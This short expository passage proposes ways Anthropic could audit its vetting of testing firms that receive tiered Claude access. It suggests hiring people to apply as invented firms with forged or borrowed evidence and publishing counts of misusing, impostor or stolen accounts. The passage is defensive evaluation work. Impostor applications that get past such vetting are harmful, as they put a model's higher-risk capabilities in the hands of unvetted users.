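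Anthropic could measure how well its vetting works by hiring people to apply as invented testing firms, with forged or borrowed evidence, and counting how many were approved for each tier. It could also publish how many approved accounts it has found misusing Claude, and how many of those belonged to impostors or had been stolen from real customers. That breakdown would help show whether Anthropic needs stricter applications, better account security or both.
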